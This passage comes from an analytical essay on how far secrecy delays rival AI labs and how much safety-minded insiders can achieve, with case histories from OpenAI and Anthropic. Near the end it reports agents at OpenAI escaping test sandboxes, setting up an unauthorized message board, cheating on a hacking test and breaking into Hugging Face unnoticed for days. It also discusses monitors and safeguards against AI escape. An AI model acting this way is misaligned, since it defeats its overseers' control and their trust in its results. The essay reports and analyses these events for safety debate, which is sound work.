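| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
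| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The differences come partly from the definition of catching up. For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day, then looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of Epoch's statistical resamples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points implies a similar lag of nearly seven months, since the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year.

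The rise from three months to four may not reflect a real change. Epoch used a different method for the earlier period, and its three-month estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

On AISI's 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these attacks involved 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

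Public benchmarks may be unreliable because their questions can end up in training data and developers can practice on similar ones. *How far behind are open models* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, measuring the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model passing the same score. The lag is almost twice as long on the private benchmarks. Some of the difference may be an artifact, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep their questions private, and those companies may run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a supposedly private mathematics benchmark, which could make closed models look better than they are.

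All these figures are based on release dates, but developers have their models before they release them. GPT-4 became available to the public 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a closed developer holds its models for four months before release and an open developer holds its models for one, a four-month gap between their releases means the open developer had the capability seven months after the closed one.

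Frontier developers worry more about each other than about open-weight models. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a leading model within two weeks of one another. All three companies guard their methods, yet their models scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch's index, a gap too small for the index to measure reliably.

### How secrets get out

Researchers talk to friends at other companies and take ideas with them when they change jobs, which helps the leading companies as well as those behind. Epoch AI points out that people move in both directions, and the richest companies can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

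Some secrets leak before a developer announces them. A journalist's article in early 2020 seems to refer to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to work leading up to it, 11 months before the company announced it. Trained parameters can leak as well. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum.

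Theft is harder to count because a company that loses a model has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Cottier left theft out of his study since it had not seemed to matter until then. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, has recently caused more argument than any other channel. It can work very well. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, though a much smaller one trained the same way scored only 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to distill R1. Epoch AI reports an estimate that MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion tokens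 from it.

Refusing to publish papers does little to stop a rival from training on a model's answers, because the rival needs only the answers, which the developer sells. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning addressed the problem more directly, since the reasoning would have been the most useful part to copy.

It is easy to overstate the role of distillation, though. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, but nobody has proved it. When its successor did just as well, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offered the simpler explanation that the Chinese company Z.ai, whose line of models goes back to 2021, is very good at building them. Epoch guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times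 smaller but doesn't eliminate it. A company that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to do a lot of trial-and-error training of its own.

### Restricted access

A developer can also announce a model and let only selected people use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and writes working attacks. It gave access to a group of large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similarly limited way in September.

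Some evidence suggests that this helped. A paper summarized in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* compared 13 of the companies that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that didn't. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than the comparison predicted, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. However, Anthropic chose the companies, and they may have been about to find more flaws anyway. The gain was only about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China.

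Unlike research secrecy, restricted access keeps a dangerous tool away from most people who would misuse it, and it makes distillation much harder because few outsiders see the model's answers. But every rival also learns that such a tool can be built. If Cottier is right about publicity, Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos Preview could do may have sped up its competitors more than a detailed technical paper would have. Anthropic could reasonably reply that defenders needed the warning and outnumber its competitors.

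The advantage of a restricted model can be fairly small. The testing company Vals had models break into simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax, a restricted OpenAI model called GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model completed 73%. The gap was wider in the harder of two scenarios, where OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. DeepSeek's attempts cost $2 or $3 each, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

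A developer can't take back an open-weight model once it is released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Epoch's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, so even a delay of a few days between publishing a fix and delivering it was dangerous.

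### How much of the lag comes from secrecy

A rival can trail by six months for reasons unrelated to secrecy. To match a new model, it has to learn that the approach works and how it works, find the computing power and the people, and then train its own version. Secrecy lengthens only the first of these steps.

The other steps in catching up take a long time. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also notes that even a company that immediately understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train one like it. If the observed lag is four to six months, that leaves about one to three months that secrecy could explain. This estimate is crude because rivals hear rumors and start early, but it shows that crediting the whole lag to secrecy can greatly overstate its effect.

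The history of the lag also suggests that secrecy has a modest effect. Leading developers have published much less about their methods since 2023, when OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and the details of its training. If hiding methods were very effective, the lag should have grown much longer since then, but Epoch's figures show no clear growth. Cloutier and colleagues think the gap closes about twice as fast with each new generation of models, though they have data on only three generations. The private benchmarks, however, show the gap widening since R1 came out in January 2025.

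These numbers may understate the effect of secrecy. Distillation became more useful as labs published fewer papers, so it may have offset part of the delay, and DeepSeek might have matched o1 in two months if it had been told how o1 was trained. A reasonable estimate is that hiding methods delays a capable rival by a few weeks to a few months. Hiding that a capability exists might delay a rival by half a year, for as long as the secret holds.

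### What a few months are worth

Even a two-month delay would outlast a three-week takeoff, during which a short lag would become a large gap in ability. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a rival four months behind trails by about 5 points on Epoch's index. If the leader started improving ten times as fast and the rival didn't, a four-month lag would equal about 47 points. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4, which scored 126 in 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues report at 174 in November 2026.

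In a fast takeoff, keeping a model's trained parameters secret would matter more than keeping the research secret. A rival wouldn't have time to read a paper, repeat the experiments and train its own model, but it could catch up the same day by stealing the parameters if it had the chips to run them. A developer that fears a fast takeoff therefore gains more from good computer security than from not publishing. It also gains more from keeping the model off the market, since outsiders can't distill a model they can't query.

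In a takeoff lasting five years, a delay of four to six months is 7% to 10% of the time available. A developer that hides one advance after another can stay a few months ahead, but the evidence since 2023 gives little reason to expect these delays to accumulate into a two-year lead. The leader also might not spend those few months on safety work.

A few months of delay can still be valuable to other people. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the British institute let models attack a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released only a few months later, succeeded in every run it completed, typically in about 43 hours and for $429. The test favored the attackers in some ways, since nobody was watching the network and a faulty router gave them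 a better starting position than the designers intended. Even so, a hospital or bank can do a lot in those few months. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a flood of serious software flaws that came to light in October, and his best guess is that it has drawn more people and money into repairing them.

Defenders can use the months before rivals catch up only if they know they have them. Nobody repairs a system against an attack that a developer has kept entirely secret, so in a gradual takeoff the delay helps most when the developer restricts the model and says openly what it can do.

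## The argument for keeping safety-minded people inside AI companies

Delaying rivals by a few months does little for safety unless someone at the leading company uses the time well. Supporters of the insider defense therefore want people who worry about catastrophe to work there. How much those people could achieve would depend on what kind of power they had.

### Six kinds of power

| Kind of power | What an insider can do with it | How she can lose it |
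|---|---|---|
| A formal vote or veto | Block a release or dismiss a chief executive | Staff and investors refuse to accept the result, or the company changes its board |
| Authority over a release test | Hold a model back until it passes | Leaders overrule her, rewrite the test or give her another job |
| Freedom to carry out cheap safety measures | Monitor a model or limit what it can reach | Colleagues complain that the measures slow them down |
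| Early information | Study a danger before outsiders hear of it | The company restricts who sees what |
| Influence on colleagues | Persuade the people who build the models | They leave or stop listening |
| The threat to leave or speak out | Make it costly for the company to ignore her | The company stops needing her, or she carries out the threat |

A formal vote looks like the strongest of these, but it works only if other people accept the result. OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 but soon lost the dispute, after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The staff had no vote, but they could threaten to leave. Authority over a release test is usually weaker still, because the company's leaders delegate it, can take it back and, as at OpenAI, make the final decision themselves.

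Safety measures that are already running probably survive a crisis best. If a team has built a system that records what the company's AI agents do, the system keeps working unless somebody turns it off, and the team doesn't have to argue for it during the crisis. An insider also keeps what she has learned, though she can lose her access quickly. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, said a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

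The threat to leave is much stronger when employees make it together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate with a dozen who threatened to leave, regardless of their legal protection. American labor law gives some protection to two or more workers who act together over working conditions. Staff who strike over something else can lose their jobs, but firing dozens of top researchers would be expensive and embarrassing.

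The essay also suggests that staff groups at rival companies could agree to refuse the same work, such as building a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. This would weaken executives' usual excuse for going ahead, which is that a competitor will do it otherwise. Executives hesitate to make such deals themselves, partly because they fear antitrust law. According to the essay, even this example may be only borderline legal, and a company outside the agreement could still build the model.

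Some of this organizing has begun. Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionize in May 2026, largely over military work. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Staff pressure has also worked at OpenAI, as Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

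But researchers may lose this power before a fast takeoff. Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that AI researchers are trying to automate their own jobs and will lose their leverage if they succeed. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could start to happen as soon as 2027. If automated research is what sets off a fast takeoff, researchers' threat to leave will be weakest when the case for staying inside depends on it most. Insiders who expect this should use the threat early to win concessions that will last without it, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

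### What the defense assumes

Stated in full, the insider defense has five premises:

- Decisive moments will occur, when a few people's choices make a large difference to what a company does.
- Insiders will still hold their posts at those moments.
- They will still judge the danger independently of their employer.
- Whoever would have had the job instead would have acted worse.
- The good they do outweighs what their work adds to the company's capabilities.

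Insiders who keep their independent judgment may be less likely to keep their jobs. Suppose a hundred worried people join a company, and after a few years half still judge it independently while the other half have come to share its outlook. If 30% of the independent half and 90% of the others still have their jobs when a decisive moment comes, 15 independent people and 45 others remain, so the independent share has fallen from half to a quarter. These figures are invented, but that share falls to some degree whenever a company is more likely to lose the people who disagree with it.

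The premise about replacements is also easy to misuse. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, addresses the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. It argues that an employer's offer is some evidence that you would do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the job is harmful. High salaries also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so each recruit probably adds to the total work done. A safety researcher can use this reasoning to show that her safety work matters, but it applies equally to whatever she contributes to the race.

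80,000 Hours therefore thinks that some jobs in safety research, security and release policy are among the best for reducing the risk, even at a company that makes things worse overall. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, including sales and fundraising, unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic even about the safety jobs. It argues that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change the odds much. If the company does find something important, the researcher's contract may also forbid her to take it elsewhere.

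### Ten people at a careless company

The most modest version of the defense relies on a few employees with no veto or board seat. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines an AI company in a great hurry that occasionally talks about risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own AI might work against it. Ten of its employees do. They have a small budget and little goodwill, and they can continue only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, finds this situation "scarily plausible", especially if powerful AI arrives soon.

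The ten safety-minded employees could collect concrete evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues. They could also set up safeguards against an AI escaping or causing other serious trouble, and do research toward a model that people could reasonably trust with important decisions. The safeguards would have to use few resources and require almost nothing of anyone else, because the company would remove anything that made other people's work harder. The safeguards could be complicated if the ten handled the complexity themselves.

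Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger from such a company. His argument is about the first few such people, and he says it doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many employees would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. It is therefore a reason for worried researchers to spread out among the developers.

Far more worried people would be outside the company than inside, and they could develop low-budget safeguards in advance for the ten to use. If the careless company was clearly in the lead, more responsible rivals could work on safety methods for it to adopt. If it was about level with several others, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research for the public benefit to people elsewhere.

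This version of the argument needs weaker premises than a plan to win a boardroom vote. The ten safety-minded employees don't have to be present for one major decision, because their safeguards work every day. And if they left, the company might not replace them, since it doesn't care much about the problem.

In the essay's comments, several people argued that even this was too optimistic. One said that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence such staff would have. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that almost anything useful would affect other people's work, because companies' systems are complicated and under many constraints. He said that reviewing the actions of a company's AI after the fact might be an exception, since it would disturb relatively few people.

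They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's total. Ten people among a thousand researchers would be 1% of the staff, and Shah thought their share of computing power would be smaller than that, because their work needs less of it than building models does and the company would value their work less. He guessed 0.3%, but added that useful safety work was possible even with so little. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment safety team when it was publicly committed to the team's work.

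Shah also asked why anyone should expect the ten to be well chosen rather than a random set of safety researchers. One of the essay's defenders conceded that some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual in the field.

The company might also shut the ten out. It could stop information from passing between teams, so that the ten had to ask the people doing risky work to inspect it themselves. Shah thought this would happen without anyone deciding it, because information travels badly in any fast-moving company of more than a thousand people. The company could also conclude that people who worry about AI turning on its makers cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or it could give its most important project to a small trusted group, with AI doing most of the work, and the ten might never hear of it. This last possibility is the most serious in a fast takeoff, because automated research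 would make such a small group sufficient.

Given all these objections, the ten could perhaps put in place only one or two kinds of safeguard. These could still be worth having at a company that would otherwise have none, but they would not slow a release or a race.

### What insiders know before everyone else

Early information is the only one of the six powers with a published numerical estimate. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Shlegeris asks how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see for him to learn as much from it, for safety purposes, as he would from a job at a frontier developer. His median guess is 2.5 months, which is similar to the median answer of company staff he has asked. He is unsure of the figure, and he hears a lot of industry gossip, so an outsider with fewer connections would be further behind.

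The advantage differs by area:

- **Safety work and attitudes.** Insiders gain the most here. They know how companies shape a model's character, what goes wrong in training and how staff deal with it. They can also see which colleagues are likely to make good decisions under pressure.
- **What models can do.** OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-4's abilities long before its release, and the company kept the work behind o1 secret for ten months. This advantage has shrunk because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them.
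- **Algorithms.** Shlegeris thinks these have mattered least for safety. One exception is a finding about how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it.

An employee learns mainly about her own company, and even there she doesn't learn everything. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. One commenter on this estimate added that insiders can run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading other people's results. Another warned that insiders may ignore good outside research because they assume their company already knows better.

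Insiders' early knowledge, like a lead over rivals, is worth more in a fast takeoff. If progress became ten times as fast, 2.5 months would bring about two years' worth at today's pace, and a ten-week takeoff would be over before outsiders learned what insiders knew at the start. The gap between insiders and outsiders might also grow. A company whose AI was speeding up its research could feel far enough ahead to stop releasing its best models, and employees might gossip less.

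But an insider who knows about a danger may not be able to do much about it. The safety researchers Shlegeris talks to usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024, gave few specific protections and routed complaints through the company's own lawyers. The company could also fire most of its staff at will, and they could lose large future payouts. Astral Codex Ten adds that someone who complains internally and then goes to the press is easy to identify. Employees who follow the proper procedure first may therefore lose the chance to speak out anonymously later.

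### Whether insiders stay independent

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives AI at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and thinks Anthropic could play an important role in that. He also thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he isn't sure, and says his decision depended more on whether his own work there would help. He also answers many of the usual objections to such a move.

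Critics say that AI companies' staff are self-selected. According to 80,000 Hours, most employees who praise a company's good intentions are being honest, but they work there partly because they believe in it. People who lose that belief tend to leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. But this selection is far from complete, because many worried employees have stayed and voiced their fears publicly. The Irish Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, and that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke out the same week. However, someone can voice such fears and still approve the next model.

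Money is a more concrete problem, because employees usually hold shares and a decision to pause could cost them a lot of money. Carlsmith accepted this conflict of interest for now, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own and his family's security. One Anthropic employee commented that he rarely thought about his shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Some staff have pledged much of their equity to charity, but donors also want their shares to be valuable, and Anthropic matches donations, which increases how much the charities stand to gain or lose.

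A company could instead pay its safety staff entirely in cash. Carlsmith notes that it would have to pay them as much in total as other researchers, or it would push talented people toward building more capable models. One argument for keeping equity is that an employee who holds it can tell colleagues she will share any loss she urges them to accept. That might persuade people inside the company, but it does little to reassure anyone outside. The objection to equity is strongest for the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, and much weaker for a team that builds monitoring software.

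Insiders can also gradually adjust to a company. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), the historian James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, explains how officials who doubted the war kept quiet about one decision to keep their influence over the next. He called this the effectiveness trap. A safety researcher can reason the same way before every release, and the reasoning may sound sensible each time.

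80,000 Hours recommends that employees keep friends and savings that don't depend on the company, and be ready to quit. Carlsmith had published many of his views before he joined, so other people can check whether they drift. But he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right. Shlegeris knows company employees who moderately changed their views about the danger after learning how their employers train models. An outsider who can't see the evidence has no good way to tell whether employees like these learned something or just adjusted to the views around them.

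Insiders could help guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, but a precise condition is hard to write. A commenter on Carlsmith's post quotes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what a pause could achieve. Most real cases will probably be unclear, so the decision would still depend on the insider's own judgment, which may have drifted.

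Finally, critics worry that respected safety researchers make a company look safer than it is. Thomson saw something similar when colleagues turned a doubter into the official dissenter and listened to him politely, which let everyone feel that they had considered the other side. Carlsmith responds by stating openly how far his endorsement goes. Before he joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. OpenAI, by contrast, used financial incentives until May 2024 to make departing staff promise not to criticize it.

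Another reply is that an insider who lends a company respectability can also take it away. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because this would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. But threatening to leave this way gives an insider leverage only if the company believes she would do it, and she can do it only once.

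### What evidence would support the premises

To show that decisive moments occur, one would need to find cases where a few people settled a decision that could have gone either way and would have been hard to reverse. Internal messages in which leaders change a release date because of a particular objection would be good evidence. If dangerous capabilities come from thousands of small steps that nobody votes on, a well-placed insider may never have much to decide, though routine monitoring could still help.

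It would be easier to measure whether insiders keep their posts. A company could count how many employees who formally objected to a release still had the same access a year later, and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who hadn't objected. Outsiders mostly lack the records for this.

If insiders are independent, they should sometimes recommend things that cost the company money, and their judgments should be close to those of outside reviewers who have seen the same evidence. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the acceleration threshold is nearly such a test, but a company's official position may differ from what its safety staff believe. A fair test would use the staff's own judgments, written down before the reviewers reported.

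The best evidence about replacements is probably what happens after people leave. When a worried safety researcher leaves, the company may hire someone equally worried and able, in which case her presence made little difference. The argument for staying depends on cases where the company hired someone less careful or left the post empty, and made worse decisions as a result.

The hardest part of the argument to prove is that the safety gain from an insider's work outweighs their contribution to capabilities, since this also depends on what they would have done elsewhere. The clearest case would be one in which insiders built a safeguard that stopped a real failure, the company would not otherwise have had that safeguard, and the insiders' work did little to make its models more powerful.

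## When insiders have changed decisions at AI companies

Since 2017, people worried about AI risk may have changed what a leading company did on about a dozen well-known occasions. For each one, it helps to ask what the company decided, who pressed for the decision, what evidence there is that they caused it, what else could explain it, and how long it lasted. Causation is the hardest to establish, because a company that employs worried people may still delay a model for other reasons.

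### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the company's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

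Open Philanthropy made the grant in the hope of gaining influence at OpenAI. It thought its work on AI risk would matter most if AI transformed the world within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Those ties probably helped Karnofsky get a hearing at OpenAI, but they also made it harder for him to judge the grant impartially.

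Open Philanthropy planned to assess later whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but it doesn't seem to have published a review that names such a change. While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI adopted a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. He presumably welcomed that promise, but there is no public evidence that he brought it about, and OpenAI's founders had worried about races from the start. In 2019 OpenAI also set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which pushed it toward faster commercial development. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

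Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI didn't need Open Philanthropy's $30 million and was really getting public support from people known for worrying about AI. The grant did look small next to the $1 billion donors had pledged when OpenAI launched. But OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised only about $135 million in total, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the money raised. If so, the grant could have bought real influence, but it also contributed more to the AI race than it seemed to at the time.

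### Two models held back in 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent those months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts who looked for ways to misuse it. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might speed up other developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly would reduce the effect, but OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months.

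Safety staff therefore got time for testing, but not a delay long enough to ease the race. It isn't clear that they had to fight for that time, since no public account names anyone who argued for an earlier release and lost. OpenAI also used the same months to improve the product, and Microsoft used them to build it into its Bing search engine. Microsoft opened a chatbot based on GPT-4 to the public five weeks before GPT-4's official release. It later admitted that it had tried an early version on some users in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

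While GPT-4 was delayed, OpenAI also released ChatGPT, which used an older model and set off a race among AI companies. Anyone who had won extra time for testing GPT-4 would have slowed that model without preventing the race.

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, after a few partner companies had tested Claude for some months.

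If Anthropic's account is right, it gave up a chance to be first with a popular chatbot. But the company's founders made this choice, so they didn't have to persuade a reluctant employer. The case is better evidence of what worried people can do by starting a company than by joining one. Another possible explanation is that the company, barely a year old, wasn't ready to serve millions of customers.

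The delay did little to slow the race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic had not announced that it was delaying its release, so its restraint could not reassure them.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The decision to hold back Claude later became part of a dispute on OpenAI's board. In October 2023 Helen Toner, a director, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for waiting and contrasted the delay with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. Altman objected to the paper and, according to press reports, tried to remove her from the board. On November 17, Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss him.

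The four directors clearly caused this decision, because they had the legal power to make it and used it. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Whether safety was the reason is disputed. The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

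Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Her account makes the law firm's distinction less clear, because a board that is supposed to protect the public from a dangerous product can't do so if it doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it, even when no particular model is in dispute.

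Altman was back within five days. Apart from loyalty, employees had a financial reason to want him back, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft had also offered them all jobs, which made their threat to leave credible. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who had used the board's strongest power, lost their seats and had less influence than before the vote.

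### A promise of computing power

Four months before that vote, OpenAI had announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike announced the promise and almost certainly had a large part in getting it. But a promise like this also helps a company recruit researchers and look responsible, so OpenAI's other leaders had other reasons to agree.

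The share was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold each year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027. The team apparently didn't get even that. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 that it had never come close to getting its share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

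Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, less than a year after announcing it. The promise had no schedule that outsiders could check, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

Later events give mixed evidence about whether worried insiders are replaceable. OpenAI lost some of its best-known safety researchers. John Schulman, who took over its alignment work, left three months later for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. But Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, in 2026 argued publicly for slowing down, so OpenAI still had a worried person in one of its most senior posts.

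### How former staff ended OpenAI's silence terms

OpenAI required people who left to promise not to criticize the company, and the departures of 2024 drew attention to this requirement. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April, refused even though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and would remove them from future agreements.

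The terms had been in place for years and OpenAI dropped them only days after people spoke out, which is good evidence that former staff caused the change. Legal risk explains the timing less well, since the terms were just as legally doubtful a month earlier. Reputational risk explains it better, but that risk arose only because former employees had spoken out and one had been willing to give up a fortune. OpenAI has not publicly reversed the decision.

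The people who forced this change had already left, so their success supports speaking out at least as much as it supports staying. But they could describe the terms only because they had worked there, and the change made it easier for later insiders to leave and criticize the company.

### Warning signs at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its AI agents escaped the environments meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and then into Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

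OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how information within the company did not reach the people who needed it. In late May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had made a new board, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring did not detect the activity until July 19.

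OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Shlegeris hoped ten employees at a careless company could put in place safeguards like this, which take few resources. Someone with the freedom to extend the monitoring to a few more tests might have done more good than someone with a vote on releases, because none of these agents was running in a released product.

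### A letter from 1,134 employees

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the US government to develop tools for slowing AI if that became necessary. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the request sound stronger, describing it as urging the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up.

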